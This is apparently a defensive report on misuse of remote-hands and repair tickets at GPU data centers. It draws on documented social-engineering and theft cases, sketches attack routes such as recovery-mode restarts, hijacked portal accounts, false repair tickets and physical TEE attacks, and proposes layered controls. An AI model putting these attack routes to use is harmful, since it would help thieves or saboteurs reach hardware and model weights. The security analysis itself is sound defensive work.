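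When a server's network connection fails, an engineer can often still control it through its console, a direct connection for a screen and keyboard or for another computer. Engineers who are far away need someone in the building to make that connection. Equinix's *Remote Console Access Requests* treats this as a non-standard service with its own policy, and recommends using one of its own laptops, which run monitoring software and do not let customers install anything. Customers can instead send a laptop to the site, in which case the session proceeds as follows:

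1. The customer creates an online meeting and puts the invitation in the order, with a description of the work and the connections needed.
2. At the agreed time, the technician logs in to the laptop and joins the meeting.
3. The technician connects the laptop to the serial port of the customer's machine.
4. The technician gives the customer control of the laptop's desktop and watches for as long as the work lasts.
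5. The customer confirms that the work is finished.
6. The technician ends the session, shuts down the laptop, records the result and closes the order.

The customer is responsible for security software on its own laptop. Equinix tells customers to keep confidential data off the laptop and to send the login details in the order, not in the package. Between sessions, the laptop can stay locked in the customer's cage.

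Having the technician watch helps, especially against obvious damage, but a technician who does not know the customer's systems can't judge most of what appears on the screen. The meeting invitation also comes from whoever placed the order, so joining the right meeting does not prove that the other person is authorized. The technician would need a separate way to recognize an authorized contact.

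Someone who connects to a server's console normally still needs a password to log in. But many systems have a recovery mode for administrators who have lost theirs, and restarting in this mode may give the person at the console full control without a password. Encrypting the disk can prevent this, unless the key is available on the machine as soon as it starts.

### A vendor's visit

Some repairs need a specialist, such as the manufacturer's field engineer. The specialist then works on the server instead of the landlord's technician, and the landlord's staff mainly decide whether to let the specialist in. Equinix told customers in *Check-in & check-out processes for MN1, MN2, MN3* (2026) that all its data centers require a ticket for access.

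The customer first creates a ticket for a work visit. According to Equinix's *Scheduling a Work Visit*, the ticket lists one to ten visitors, the place, the dates and the work, and can cover up to 14 days. If a visiting engineer has no portal account, the customer enters the engineer's email address or mobile number, and the system sends a unique QR code to it. Equinix's *Entering and Exiting an IBX* (IBX is the company's name for its data centers) adds that the person who ordered the visit receives copies of all the codes and can pass them on.

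On arrival, the engineer calls security on an intercom, then scans the code at a kiosk or types in the order number. The engineer must also show government photo ID with a name that matches the ticket. Security staff then escort the engineer to the customer's space or, at some sites, issue an access card, as Equinix's *Visiting an IBX* describes. The escort is free and can open the cage, but customers who want someone to stay and supervise the work must order and pay for that separately. Without supervision, the engineer may work unobserved, apart from any cameras.

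Other landlords have similar rules. CoreSite, an American operator, does not accept nicknames on access requests. At Iron Mountain, someone from the customer's access list or the landlord's staff escorts people admitted by an Access Administrator to their destination. Global Switch issues visitors a new card each day, and those who will work unsupervised must first pass a test on the site's rules.

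Permanent badges stop working if they go unused for 30 days at Global Switch, 90 days at CoreSite or a year at Equinix. Shorter limits leave fewer forgotten badges active, but they inconvenience customers whose servers rarely need a visit.

These checks establish two separate facts, the visitor's identity and the customer's authorization, and good evidence of one can be mistaken for evidence of the other. A passport can prove that the visitor is the person named on the ticket, but not that the customer wanted that person there.

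| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo identification that matches the ticket | The visitor is the person named | Whether the customer wanted the visit |
| QR code | The visitor has the code for this visit | Who passed it on |
| Ticket from the customer's portal account | Someone using that account arranged the visit | Whether it was the account's owner |
| Confirmation from a known contact at the customer | The customer wants the visit | Whether the person at the door is the one expected |

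If an intruder has taken over an authorized contact's account, the name on the ticket could belong to an accomplice with a genuine passport, so stricter document checks would not help. The landlord needs both the first and last kinds of evidence in the table. Equinix's guest rule provides both. Customers with the right permission can sign in up to five people at the kiosk but must accompany them, which shows that someone from the customer wants the guests there.

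A valid access card also does not prove that the person carrying it is authorized to enter. In October 2006, thieves stole equipment from the London data center of the internet provider Easynet. Data Center Knowledge (2007) relays a report that nobody challenged them because they apparently had valid swipe cards. It does not explain how they got the cards.

### Canadian Bitcoins

The clearest documented case of an impostor obtaining remote-hands work took place in Ottawa on 1 October 2013. The victim was Canadian Bitcoins, a small company that bought and sold bitcoin. It kept a server in a data center run by Granite Networks, which the telecommunications company Rogers was taking over. The theft became public in March 2014, when the *Ottawa Citizen* obtained the text of the conversation between the thief and the data center's staff.

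A thief opened a web chat with the data center used by Canadian Bitcoins and claimed to be the exchange's owner, James Grant. According to DatacenterDynamics, the chat tool was meant for sales, and the thief used it to ask staff to restart a server in recovery mode, which bypassed the server's security. Miller (2014), in *Bitcoin Exchange Blames Data Center Provider for $100,000 Theft*, quotes the *Citizen*'s report that no one asked the thief to prove his identity during the chat, which lasted nearly two hours, and that a support worker opened Grant's locked enclosure, plugged in a laptop and gave the thief access to the company's servers.

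The thief emptied a wallet of 149.94 bitcoins. News reports valued them at about $100,000, or $667 each, which was close to the price when the story appeared. In early October 2013 a bitcoin cost roughly $130, so they were worth about $20,000 on the day of the theft. In a statement quoted by HuffPost (2014), the company said that the bitcoins were its own and that it stored none for customers. It kept the rest of its bitcoins offline in a safety deposit box, according to CoinDesk's *Canadian Bitcoin Exchange Loses $100k in Unorthodox Attack*, and this limited the loss more effectively than anything at the data center did.

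The support worker's actions closely resembled the console service that landlords sell today. Opening a customer's enclosure, attaching a laptop and handing over control are legitimate tasks, and the worker seems to have performed them competently. The fault was that a name typed into a chat window was enough to authorize them. Calling Grant on a number already on file would probably have ended the attempt within minutes.

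Rogers replied that the situation was "unique to this customer" and that its security followed industry best practice. In the longer statement quoted by Business Insider India's *This Has To Be The Easiest Bitcoin Heist Of All Time* (2014), it added that it had reviewed its processes and was helping customers use all its security features. The statement does not deny that staff skipped the identity check. An email to Rogers customers, posted on Reddit, said more specifically that the theft happened before Rogers had full control of the site, and that Rogers introduced its own security procedures once it did.

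Rogers had announced the purchase only a few days before the theft, which supports its explanation. But the explanation is not very reassuring for customers, because the industry is growing and landlords often buy one another. Staff may keep their old habits after a site changes owners, so customers should ask which procedures apply at each building rather than rely on the parent company's general policy.

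Reports also differ on what Rogers offered. DatacenterDynamics reports full compensation, while Miller and CoinDesk report a credit but don't give its size. A credit is much more likely, because Miller's source is what Rogers told the *Citizen*, and CoinDesk adds that Grant covered the loss himself and was reportedly considering legal action, which would be odd if Rogers had offered to repay everything. Grant moved his equipment to another data center, and the Ottawa police opened an investigation.

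### Linode's support interface

An earlier bitcoin theft had much the same result without anyone entering a building. On 1 March 2012 an intruder got into the support staff's web portal at Linode, a hosting company that rented out virtual servers (software machines that share physical hardware). According to IEEE Spectrum's *Thousands of Bitcoins stolen in a hack on Linode*, the intruder looked for customers with bitcoin wallets, entered their accounts, restarted their machines and changed the passwords that gave full control of them.

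The intruder compromised eight accounts. Known losses totaled 46,703 bitcoins, then worth $228,845, according to SiliconANGLE's *Linode Breach Leads to Massive Heist of 46,000 BTC from Bitcoinica, Faucet* (2012). The trading platform Bitcoinica lost 43,554 of them, while Gavin Andresen, bitcoin's lead programmer, lost five.

The restart had the same purpose as the one in Ottawa, but Linode had automated it. *Linode*, an undated case study, explains that the maintenance interface could reset a server's main password by restarting the server in single-user mode, a kind of recovery mode. This helps customers who have forgotten their password, but it also gives control of the server to anyone who controls the interface. Disk encryption that requires a passphrase at startup would at least have made the machines harder to get into after a restart.

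The intruder may not have deceived anyone. *linode.com hacked?* (stuxnet, 2012), a post on a security mailing list, reproduces an email to one victim in which Linode blamed "compromised credentials". The case study instead describes a vulnerability in the support system and says Linode never disclosed what kind. A stolen password, a software flaw or a deceived employee could each explain the intrusion, so the case is good evidence of how much power support tools can hold but weak evidence about social engineering.

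According to Linode's incident report, quoted in *Watch Bitcoin Robbery in Slow Motion* (Matonis, 2012), the portal logged all activity, which let the company trace the intruder to those eight customers on the same day. Okta needed weeks to compile a similar list in 2023.

### The King's Cross robbery

Visitors can also get past a ticket system by claiming an authority that doesn't require a ticket, such as that of the police. At about 9 p.m. on 6 December 2007, three to five men dressed as police officers came to a Verizon Business data center near King's Cross in London. They told staff they were investigating reports of people on the roof, according to The Register's *Police launch hunt for bogus bobbies* (2007). They then tied up the five staff members and took computer equipment. Real police arrived just after 10 p.m.

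Police said the men took motherboards. Press reports put the value of the stolen equipment at more than $4 million, but police did not give a figure. Verizon said the robbery interrupted service. Banks and other financial companies used the site, but Data Center Knowledge found conflicting reports about whether the robbery affected them directly.

The men used deception only to get through the door, and then they used force. Better portal roles or QR codes would not have stopped them, because nobody expects police to book a visit. A site can keep unexpected officers outside the secure area while staff call the police on a number they look up themselves. Genuine officers may sometimes have to enter at once, so the site also needs inner doors that no guard can open alone.

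Thieves repeatedly targeted London data centers in this period. Data Center Knowledge's *Another UK Colo Theft Hobbles* counts a later break-in at a Cable & Wireless site in Watford as the area's fifth equipment theft since October 2006. These thieves took hardware, and the reports do not suggest that they wanted the data on it. GPU servers are worth far more than most of the equipment in those buildings was, so a thief today could plausibly want either the servers themselves or model weights.

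### What portals have changed since 2013

A stranger could not simply repeat the Ottawa conversation with a landlord that follows the procedures above, because the order would have to come from an account with the right permission. The system would also record which account placed it. Smaller landlords do not have to build such a system themselves. ServiceNow's *Submit a Remote Hands Request* (2026) describes a ready-made form that connects customers with on-site staff, and Iron Mountain and Global Switch both run their portals on ServiceNow's software.

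Portals have made it much more important to protect the customer's account, because a false ticket from a hijacked account looks normal to the technician. By contrast, the support worker in 2013 had two hours of conversation in which to become suspicious.

Some landlords still accept requests outside the portal as exceptions. Equinix customers without the necessary portal permission can contact its service desk to arrange a visit, and Iron Mountain accepts access approvals by email. These exceptions are useful because a customer may lose access to the portal during the same outage that makes a visit urgent. But staff then have to check for themselves who is asking and what that person may order. A landlord can allow the exceptions and still require a callback to an authorized contact before anyone opens a cage.

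Programming interfaces add a risk that the Ottawa data center's chat window did not have, because a thief who steals a program's credentials may be able to order work at several sites without speaking to anyone. Customers can reduce the damage by using separate credentials for each site and barring routine scripts from ordering removals, shipments or console sessions, if the landlord's system allows such limits.

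## Where ticket authorization can fail for GPU servers

A customer portal records which account sent a ticket, but not who was using the account or whether any machine needed the work. Before the work starts, people and software have to answer six questions. Each answer can be wrong in a different way and needs its own kind of control.

| Question | How the answer goes wrong | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
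| Is the requester the account holder? | An intruder uses a hijacked account or a program's stolen key | A fresh login with a security key for risky orders |
| May that account order this act here? | One role covers all kinds of work at all sites | Separate permissions for each act, site and group of machines |
| Who can change the list of authorized contacts? | One account can add a contact on its own | A second approver, and a notice to existing contacts |
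| Does the wording limit the work? | The ticket leaves someone to decide the details later | Fixed fields for the act, the machine and the time |
| Does the technician check it against anything but the ticket? | The ticket matches the label on the rack, and nobody looks further | A record that the requester cannot edit |
| Does the customer hear of it through a channel the requester does not control? | Notices go to addresses that the requester chose | Notices to contacts on file, before risky work begins |

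In the Canadian Bitcoins theft, staff never verified who was asking. Today's portals are much better at verifying identity and limiting what each account can order, so the other four questions deserve more attention than they usually get.

The contact list matters most because many of the other safeguards depend on it. Someone who can add a contact can invent a person the provider will recognize, give that person permission to order work, and have notices sent to them. Two-party approval also fails if one account can create the second party. Changing the list should therefore be harder than placing any order that depends on it. The list also needs regular pruning, since engineers who have left the company may still be on it.

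Precise wording in a ticket limits the damage from a false ticket or an honest mistake. If the ticket is to replace one named part in one server, the technician has a reason to stop when someone asks for something else. A console session is harder to limit because the ticket describes only how the session starts. The person at the other end decides what happens next, so approving a session in effect approves whatever the console allows.

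### Checking the ticket against the machine

A technician who compares the ticket with the rack label learns only that the requester knows where the server is. To learn whether the server needs work, the technician needs information from another source, which large operators already collect for other reasons. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz et al., 2026) describes how Google collects it for its own AI machines.

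Monitoring software takes a suspect machine offline and tests it for many hours. If the machine fails, a diagnostic model picks the likely faulty part from more than 100 replaceable ones, and the system prescribes a repair for the technician. The machine then goes through the tests again. If several repairs fail, expert technicians take over.

Google built the system to save time, and it reduced downtime on GPU machines by 18.3 percent. Starting each repair from a failed test also improves security, because an impostor who can only write tickets cannot supply the test result. This protection fails if the same work can be ordered another way or if the intruder controls the monitoring software. The final test checks only that a machine works, so a machine that someone has altered could still pass.

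A colocation landlord can't copy this arrangement alone, because it normally can't see its customers' test results. The GPU cloud would have to attach the results to the ticket or confirm them when the landlord asks.

The six checks also protect much less if they depend on one another. Suppose each has an even chance of stopping a false ticket. If they are independent, 1 false ticket in 64 gets past all six. If four of them rely on the same portal account, an intruder who passes one passes all four, and 1 in 8 gets through. These odds are only illustrative, but a customer can easily find out how many of its own checks would fail if an intruder controlled one account.

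### When the site never hears from the developer

A developer that rents servers usually has to order physical work through its GPU cloud, which opens a ticket with the landlord and perhaps another with the manufacturer. Each company checks the one that contacted it. The request that reaches the technician might not identify the developer, let alone the person who first asked for the work.

A callback is a weaker check when the developer's requests reach the landlord through a cloud provider. The landlord can phone the cloud's authorized contact, who may truthfully confirm that the cloud sent the ticket, even though nobody at the developer wanted the work. A false request that enters at the developer's end therefore looks more credible at each step. This arrangement also delays detection, because the landlord sends its completion notice to the cloud, and the developer may see only that a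 server stopped.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs that five companies jointly ran to train a language model with 102 billion parameters. SK Telecom ran the cloud, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the software that managed the jobs, NVIDIA handled the hardware, and VAST Data handled the storage.

In a performance problem Lablup described, training took more than eight hours to start, and none of the companies involved could explain the delay from its own data. They found the cause by putting everyone's measurements on one timeline, and cut the startup to less than eight minutes. An unexpected repair would be similarly hard to explain, because the developer knows which job stopped, the cloud provider knows which server it was on, and the landlord knows who opened the cage.

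The original approval could stay attached to the request as a reference that any of the companies can check with the developer. The reference need not show the landlord what the server is running. But the developer would have to answer these checks at all hours, and many customers rent from a cloud provider to avoid dealing with repairs. A reasonable compromise is to require the developer's approval while a machine still holds the developer's work or data, and to let the cloud provider decide alone once it has moved the work elsewhere and erased the data.

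### Why a false repair ticket looks routine

Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3, which Lablup cites, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about 8 a day. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 a day.

Newer figures vary widely. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports Meta's experience with larger clusters. The table converts its rates and those from other sources to interruptions or failures per day on 100,000 GPUs, assuming eight GPUs per server where a source counts servers.

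| Source | Reported rate | Per day on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 419 in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | 47 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 29 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 80 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | 61 |
| Erben and colleagues, cited by Lablup | About one every 30 minutes | 48 |
| Wen and colleagues, citing earlier work | One every 15 to 18 minutes | 80–96 |

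Meta's two recent rates differ by a factor of almost three. Younger hardware or a broader definition of failure could account for some of the gap. Salpekar and colleagues also describe the higher rate as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. Lablup's rate is based on only 17 events, some of which were slowdowns rather than breakdowns. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in AI training, cites a failure every 45 minutes at Microsoft and at least one a day at ByteDance, but these rates can't be scaled without the number of GPUs involved. Several dozen interruptions a day is a fair working figure for a cluster of this size.

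Many GPU server faults can be fixed without anyone in the building. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78 percent of interruptions on a 32,000-GPU job to hardware, but automation removed many faulty servers from the job, and restarting usually cleared faults in the operating system kernel. Of the seven GPU error codes that Lablup lists, three call for restarting the program, three for resetting the GPU and one for rebooting the server, all of which staff can normally do remotely.

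Even work described as "manual" may be done by typing a command. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of the American academic supercomputer Delta, reports that long-lasting GPU errors usually needed a manual reset. Waiting for jobs to finish, doing maintenance and rebooting could take up to 48 hours.

IBM's failure rates are a better starting point for estimating hands-on work. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. If those are percentages of servers, a 100,000-GPU cluster with 12,500 servers would have 250 to 625 hardware failures a month, or about 8 to 21 a day.

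If a site does, say, 10 hands-on repairs a day, it handles 3,650 genuine repair tickets a year, and staff would have to spot a single false one among them. Technicians could spend their whole careers there without knowingly seeing one. A manager asked to approve every ticket would probably start approving them out of habit. If software could match 95 percent of the genuine tickets to failed tests, staff would have to question only the remaining 180 or so a year, about one every two days, plus any false ticket with no failure behind it.

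Repeat visits to the same server can be legitimate. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. One server had GPU failures on 20 October, 9 November and 29 November 2025, so a third request to work on it within six weeks could have been genuine.

Time pressure makes it harder to verify repair tickets. In ordinary large-scale training, one failed GPU stops the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues found that recovery at 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes, so with a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would do useful work only 44 percent of the time. Their alternative lets the rest of the cluster continue while one group of GPUs recovers, which raises useful time to 80 percent. They designed it for efficiency, but like spare servers, it also gives staff time to verify the repair ticket before anyone works on a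 broken server.

### What physical work can expose

Three protections limit what someone can gain from physical work on a server. Disk encryption makes a drive unreadable without its key. Verified boot lets a machine start only software that its owner or manufacturer has approved. Confidential computing isolates data in use inside the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE), which the rest of the system can't read, and many designs also encrypt that data in memory.

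| Physical act | What it puts at risk | What still helps | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Work in progress, and control of the machine if it starts in a recovery mode | Disk encryption and verified boot | The time lost |
| Console session | Anything the logged-in account can reach | A separate login, and confidential computing for data inside the TEE | A session that someone left open |
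| Removed drive | Stored weights, logs and keys | Disk encryption with the key kept elsewhere | Everything, if the key leaves with the drive |
| Swapped part | The machine's firmware and the accuracy of its results | Verified boot and attestation | Parts that neither one checks |
| Access to the BMC | Control over power, startup and the console | All three protections, if the BMC cannot turn them off | Availability, and any settings the BMC can change |

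Restarting one server at a random moment during the main phase of Lablup's training run would have set the job back by about 98 minutes on average. The software saved the model's state about every 133 minutes, so a restart would have lost about half that much work on average, and reloading the saved state took a median of 31 minutes. Across the 480 GPUs in use, the delay amounts to nearly 800 hours of GPU time. The intruder would gain only the interruption, but that may be enough for an extortionist.

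How much of a model a stolen component reveals depends on where the weights are stored. During training, they sit in GPU memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Lablup's configuration also spread each copy of the model over ten servers, so no single server held a complete copy. Complete saved copies were on the shared storage system, which contained 963 terabytes by the end of the period studied. Storage hardware therefore needs stricter rules than GPU hardware, even though the GPUs cost more.

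Servers that answer users' requests are different because each group of them needs a complete copy of the model. A server like those in Lablup's cluster has about 1.5 terabytes of GPU memory. The 102-billion-parameter model would take up about 0.2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it would easily fit on one server. If the server also keeps a copy on a local drive to start faster, someone who removes that drive has the complete weights and can use them unless they are encrypted.

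A swapped part may do harm that nobody connects with the repair. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers that produced wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, the fault had changed 32 parameters out of two trillion. These faults were accidental, but deliberate ones could be at least as hard to find, which supports Thiergart's warning that sabotage might first appear as gradual underperformance. Meta's team now has suspect servers repeat the same calculation and compares the results, which would also catch some tampering.

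### The physical limits of confidential computing

Confidential computing may not protect customers from a dishonest or deceived provider, because the provider has physical access to the server. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, a summary of research by its computer scientists, describes trusted execution environments (TEEs) as protecting whole virtual machines or GPUs even when an attacker fully controls the system's software. In 2025, however, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that could defeat this protection when the attacker had physical access.

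Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks on its processors were specific to third-generation Xeon servers with older DDR4 memory. The TEE.fail attack extended the WireTap research to DDR5 memory and newer Xeons, including the Xeon 6. Neither Intel nor AMD treats this as a fault it has to fix. Intel repeats that such attacks are outside the scope of its protections, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for the same reason.

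TEE.fail showed that an attacker who takes the keys processors use for attestation can also run a GPU job outside the protected environment and still pass NVIDIA's check. A customer relying on attestation alone would see no sign of a problem.

Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail is cheap and simple but requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel as well as have physical access to the machine. This is a real obstacle for an attacker using a false ticket, because the physical work alone would not be enough. It is less of an obstacle for a dishonest cloud provider, which may have both kinds of access, even though TEEs are supposed to protect the customer in that situation.

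In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that a lasting solution requires changes to the processors, but that waiting for them is unrealistic in 2026. Sakurai proposes that, in the meantime, organizations issue a certificate for each processor they manage, so that a customer can check whether a machine belongs to a guarded data center. The check adds only a few milliseconds and stops an attacker from passing off a machine at home as one in the cloud.

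The proposal assumes that attackers cannot reach the organization's own machines, and Sakurai leaves poor site management out of scope. A false ticket could give an attacker access to those machines while the certificate remained valid. The certificate would still be useful afterward, because the organization can revoke it without waiting for the chip maker. A cloud provider could revoke it whenever a server leaves its custody or a visit turns out to be unauthorized.

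Confidential computing is still useful against remote intruders, curious administrators and most routine remote-hands work. Restarting a server or moving a network cable doesn't give a technician the access these attacks need. Unsupervised work inside the case and removal of a whole server are much riskier, so the landlord should not authorize them through the simple process used for restarts.

### Equipment that leaves the building

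A server in transit is not protected by the landlord's cameras and locked cages, and AI hardware has attracted cargo thieves in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, published in October and based on an NBC report, puts thefts of computing and related equipment since June at more than $100 million, including $38 million from one theft in Reno, Nevada. The thieves hacked accounts, used phishing, rammed vehicles and faked GPS signals.

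Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, puts AI hardware theft at $150 million in total, which may cover a longer period. These thefts are part of a larger trade in stolen freight, with cargo theft of all kinds costing $725 million in 2025 (Rogelberg, *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*, 2026).

The thieves do not always need deception. *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (TechSpot, 2026) describes attacks on trucks traveling from Silicon Valley to Southern California. In other cases the method is unknown. *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas* (Brink, 2026) reports that Oakland police are investigating the loss and that the carrier's identity remains unclear.

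In the case most like a false ticket, which Frankel reported for the *Washington Post* in March 2026, a man posing as the assigned driver left with 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules, together worth $31 million. The shipping company suspected nothing, and officials did not know how he had become part of the arrangements. He had agreed to let the company track his phone, but the signal stopped about an hour outside El Paso. The empty trailer turned up days later in California.

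The phone was a poor safeguard because the suspect controlled it, just as a requester may control the email address that receives a ticket's notices. A tracker packed with the goods would be better, although thieves who can fake or block GPS signals could defeat it. The strongest check is for the site to confirm the driver and vehicle with the carrier before the truck leaves, using contact details that did not come from the driver or the pickup order.

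These thieves took freight on the road or at pickup. The reports do not describe anyone using a data center's ticket system or suggest that the thieves wanted model weights, which brand-new servers would not contain. But a used server going back to the manufacturer or to a recycler may still hold drives with weights, logs or access keys. Customers can keep the drives, or erase them before anyone schedules a pickup, so that they lose only the hardware if the shipment is diverted.

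### Has anyone stolen weights with a false ticket?

There is no public case of an attacker obtaining model weights this way. RAND counts one certain and one arguable leak of a leading model by early 2024, involving Meta and Mistral. Both leaks came from outsiders who had received the files legitimately. Meta had shared its model with researchers, and Mistral blamed a customer's employee.

A thief who wants weights is more likely to break in remotely. RAND notes that developers have to keep commercial models available online, which limits how far the models can be isolated. A remote intruder can look for the complete files on shared storage, try again after a failure and stay in another country. Someone who orders physical work has to choose the right machine in advance, may get only an encrypted drive or part of a model, and leaves behind a ticket, camera footage and a technician who may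 remember the job.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the physical route is safe, since companies may not discover such a theft or may have no duty to announce it. Better network monitoring could also make the physical route more attractive. For now, a false ticket is more credible as a way to interrupt training or steal valuable hardware. Neither requires breaking encryption, and an interruption needs only one technician to follow an ordinary instruction.

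## Making on-site work on GPU servers harder to misuse

Replacing a failed GPU is one of the most routine jobs a data-center technician does, so it is a good test of whether a safer process would be practical. Suppose one of the eight GPUs in a server fails at 2 a.m. A GPU cloud owns the server, rents it to an AI developer and keeps it in a landlord's building. The cloud can handle the repair in seven steps, each making a different kind of misuse harder.

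*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, notes that AI data centers do not yet have an established security standard of their own. The draft covers their computing systems and leaves buildings and staff to a separate project. The steps below therefore combine NIST's general maintenance rules with measures that RAND and others have proposed for protecting model weights. The times are estimates and assume 45 minutes of hands-on work.

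| Step | Misuse it hinders | Added delay | Added staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A monitoring alarm opens the request | Repairs that no machine needs | None, if the tests already run | None after setup |
| 2. A second person approves it with a separate security key | Orders from one hijacked account | 5 to 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 3. The site receives a signed order for one machine, part, act and time window | Altered, vague or reused tickets | A few minutes | 2 minutes |
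| 4. The cloud empties the server and withdraws its keys | Theft of data, or interruption of a running job | None if the job has already stopped, otherwise minutes to hours | None, if automated |
| 5. An escort or a camera follows the work | Acts outside the order | Up to a few hours if no escort is free | 45 minutes for an escort, or 10 to review a recording |
| 6. Staff account for the old part and any storage | Theft or diversion of equipment | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
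| 7. The server passes attestation before it returns to service | Altered firmware and unexpected parts | Minutes | None, unless it fails |

### From the alarm to the signed order

The cloud's monitoring software opens the request and attaches the failed test, as Google's repair system does. Nobody can start an ordinary repair just by describing a fault. Software will miss some problems, such as a loose cable or a smell of burning, so engineers also need a way to report faults, and a colleague should confirm those reports. An account that can edit test results should not be able to approve repairs. Otherwise, an intruder who took it over could fake a failed test and then approve the repair.

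The on-call engineer checks the request, and a second person approves it with their own security key. The approval covers the exact text on the screen, so any later edit cancels it. NIST calls this dual authorization and suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, reproduces this guidance. No single help desk agent should be able to replace both people's keys.

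Approvers who see ten genuine requests a day may stop reading them closely. The cloud provider can test for this by inserting a fake request about once a week. If approvers approve 5 of the roughly 50 fake requests in a year, they miss about 10 percent, which is more useful to know than whether they completed their training.

The cloud's ordering system then turns the request into a work order, such as "Replace GPU 5 in server 213, rack C14, between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., and do nothing else." It adds a digital signature, a code calculated from the text with a private key that only this system holds. The landlord's system checks the code with a matching public key that the two companies exchanged earlier. Changing a single character of the order makes the check fail, so an intruder in the ticket portal can't redirect the technician to another machine. Each order also includes a unique number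 and an expiry time, which prevent anyone from reusing it later.

A landlord whose portal can't check signatures can still receive the signed order as an attachment. Its shift leader would phone the cloud provider on a number already on file and compare the order number, machine and part. Neither method helps if an intruder controls the signing system, so that system should sign only orders that both people have approved.

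Narrow work orders will sometimes cause a second visit. If the technician finds another failed part, the work stops until the cloud provider issues a new order. The cloud provider can avoid some of these visits by listing likely extra parts in the original order, but this gives the technician more latitude.

### While the server is open

The order becomes active only when the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to servers, shows that the server is empty, so a false ticket alone can't interrupt a running job. In this example, the failed GPU has probably stopped the job already. A server that answers users' requests must first finish them or pass them to another server.

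The cloud next withdraws the server's disk keys and shuts the machine down, which clears the GPU memory. Under a stricter NIST rule, reproduced in *MA*, an online copy of the maintenance controls, the organization must clear the memory and remove or disconnect the drives before maintenance staff without the necessary clearance begin work. It must also prepare alternatives where it can't do this. Removing every drive from a GPU server would mean more handling and more chances to lose one. Encrypting the drives and keeping the keys elsewhere is a reasonable alternative for most repairs.

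The BMC may keep running on standby power after the server shuts down. The cloud provider should block the BMC from changing startup settings or installing firmware during the visit, and unplug the server before anyone opens it.

Someone then has to make sure the technician does only what the order allows. NIST's rule for uncleared staff, reproduced in Cloudaware's *MA-5(1) Maintenance Personnel*, requires an escort who is fully cleared, authorized and technically qualified, so a guard who just unlocks the cage would not satisfy it. Such escorts are expensive, and the landlord may not employ any.

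Filming costs less but helps only if somebody watches the recording. The cloud provider's staff should watch it, because the landlord's staff would be checking their own colleagues. The cloud provider can also put numbered seals on parts that the order does not cover, such as the drive bays, and ask for photographs before and after the work. A broken seal is much easier to notice than a few seconds of suspicious movement in a 45-minute video.

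*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper, goes further and recommends looking at seals, locks and cameras for enclosures around AI chips, along with access procedures that prevent people from disguising tampering as maintenance. It estimates that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years, which is a modest research budget for the industry but too much for most individual tenants.

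### Before the server returns to work

The technician scans the serial numbers of both GPUs. The old GPU's number should match the order, and the new one's should match the manufacturer's shipping notice. The old GPU then stays in a sealed bag in a locked cabinet until a separate approved order releases it. It should no longer hold any of the developer's data, but it may still be worth stealing for its parts.

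Drives need stricter treatment. If this repair had involved one, the cloud provider would have kept or destroyed it, even if the warranty normally required its return. Some manufacturers sell an option that lets customers keep failed drives, and its price is easy to justify for a machine that has held model weights.

The last step is attestation, and even a legitimate GPU replacement changes its result, so the checking software needs a record of the expected change. It should accept only the new serial number listed in the order and hold the server back if anything else has changed, such as the BMC's firmware. Reinstalling the operating system is not an adequate substitute for attestation. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive both reinstallation and disk replacement. Once the server passes, the key service releases the disk keys and the scheduler can assign it jobs again.

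Attestation on current AI chips has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues want each chip to prove its identity and firmware without relying on the host computer, but they report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor's protected environment to isolate memory and verify code. The chips' protections also don't cover physical attacks, so escorts, cameras and seals still matter even when a server passes every automated test.

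### Checks that fail together

Suppose three checks miss 10, 20 and 30 percent of false tickets. If the checks are independent, 0.6 percent of false tickets get past all three (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3). But if one stolen account can satisfy the first two, they work as a single check. If that combined check misses 10 percent of false tickets, 3 percent get past all three (0.1 × 0.3).

The 3 percent figure includes attackers who fail to steal the account. An attacker who already has it faces only the last check, which misses 30 percent of false tickets. Out of 1,000 false tickets, 6 would get through independent checks, 30 through linked checks, and 300 if every attacker held the account.

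RAND counts layers of security as independent only if the security team believes that each would hold even if all the others failed completely. It calls for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Most of the seven repair steps would not qualify on their own. For instance, a recording does not stop a technician who follows a false order exactly. Disk encryption comes closest, because it still protects a stolen drive after every check on the ticket has failed.

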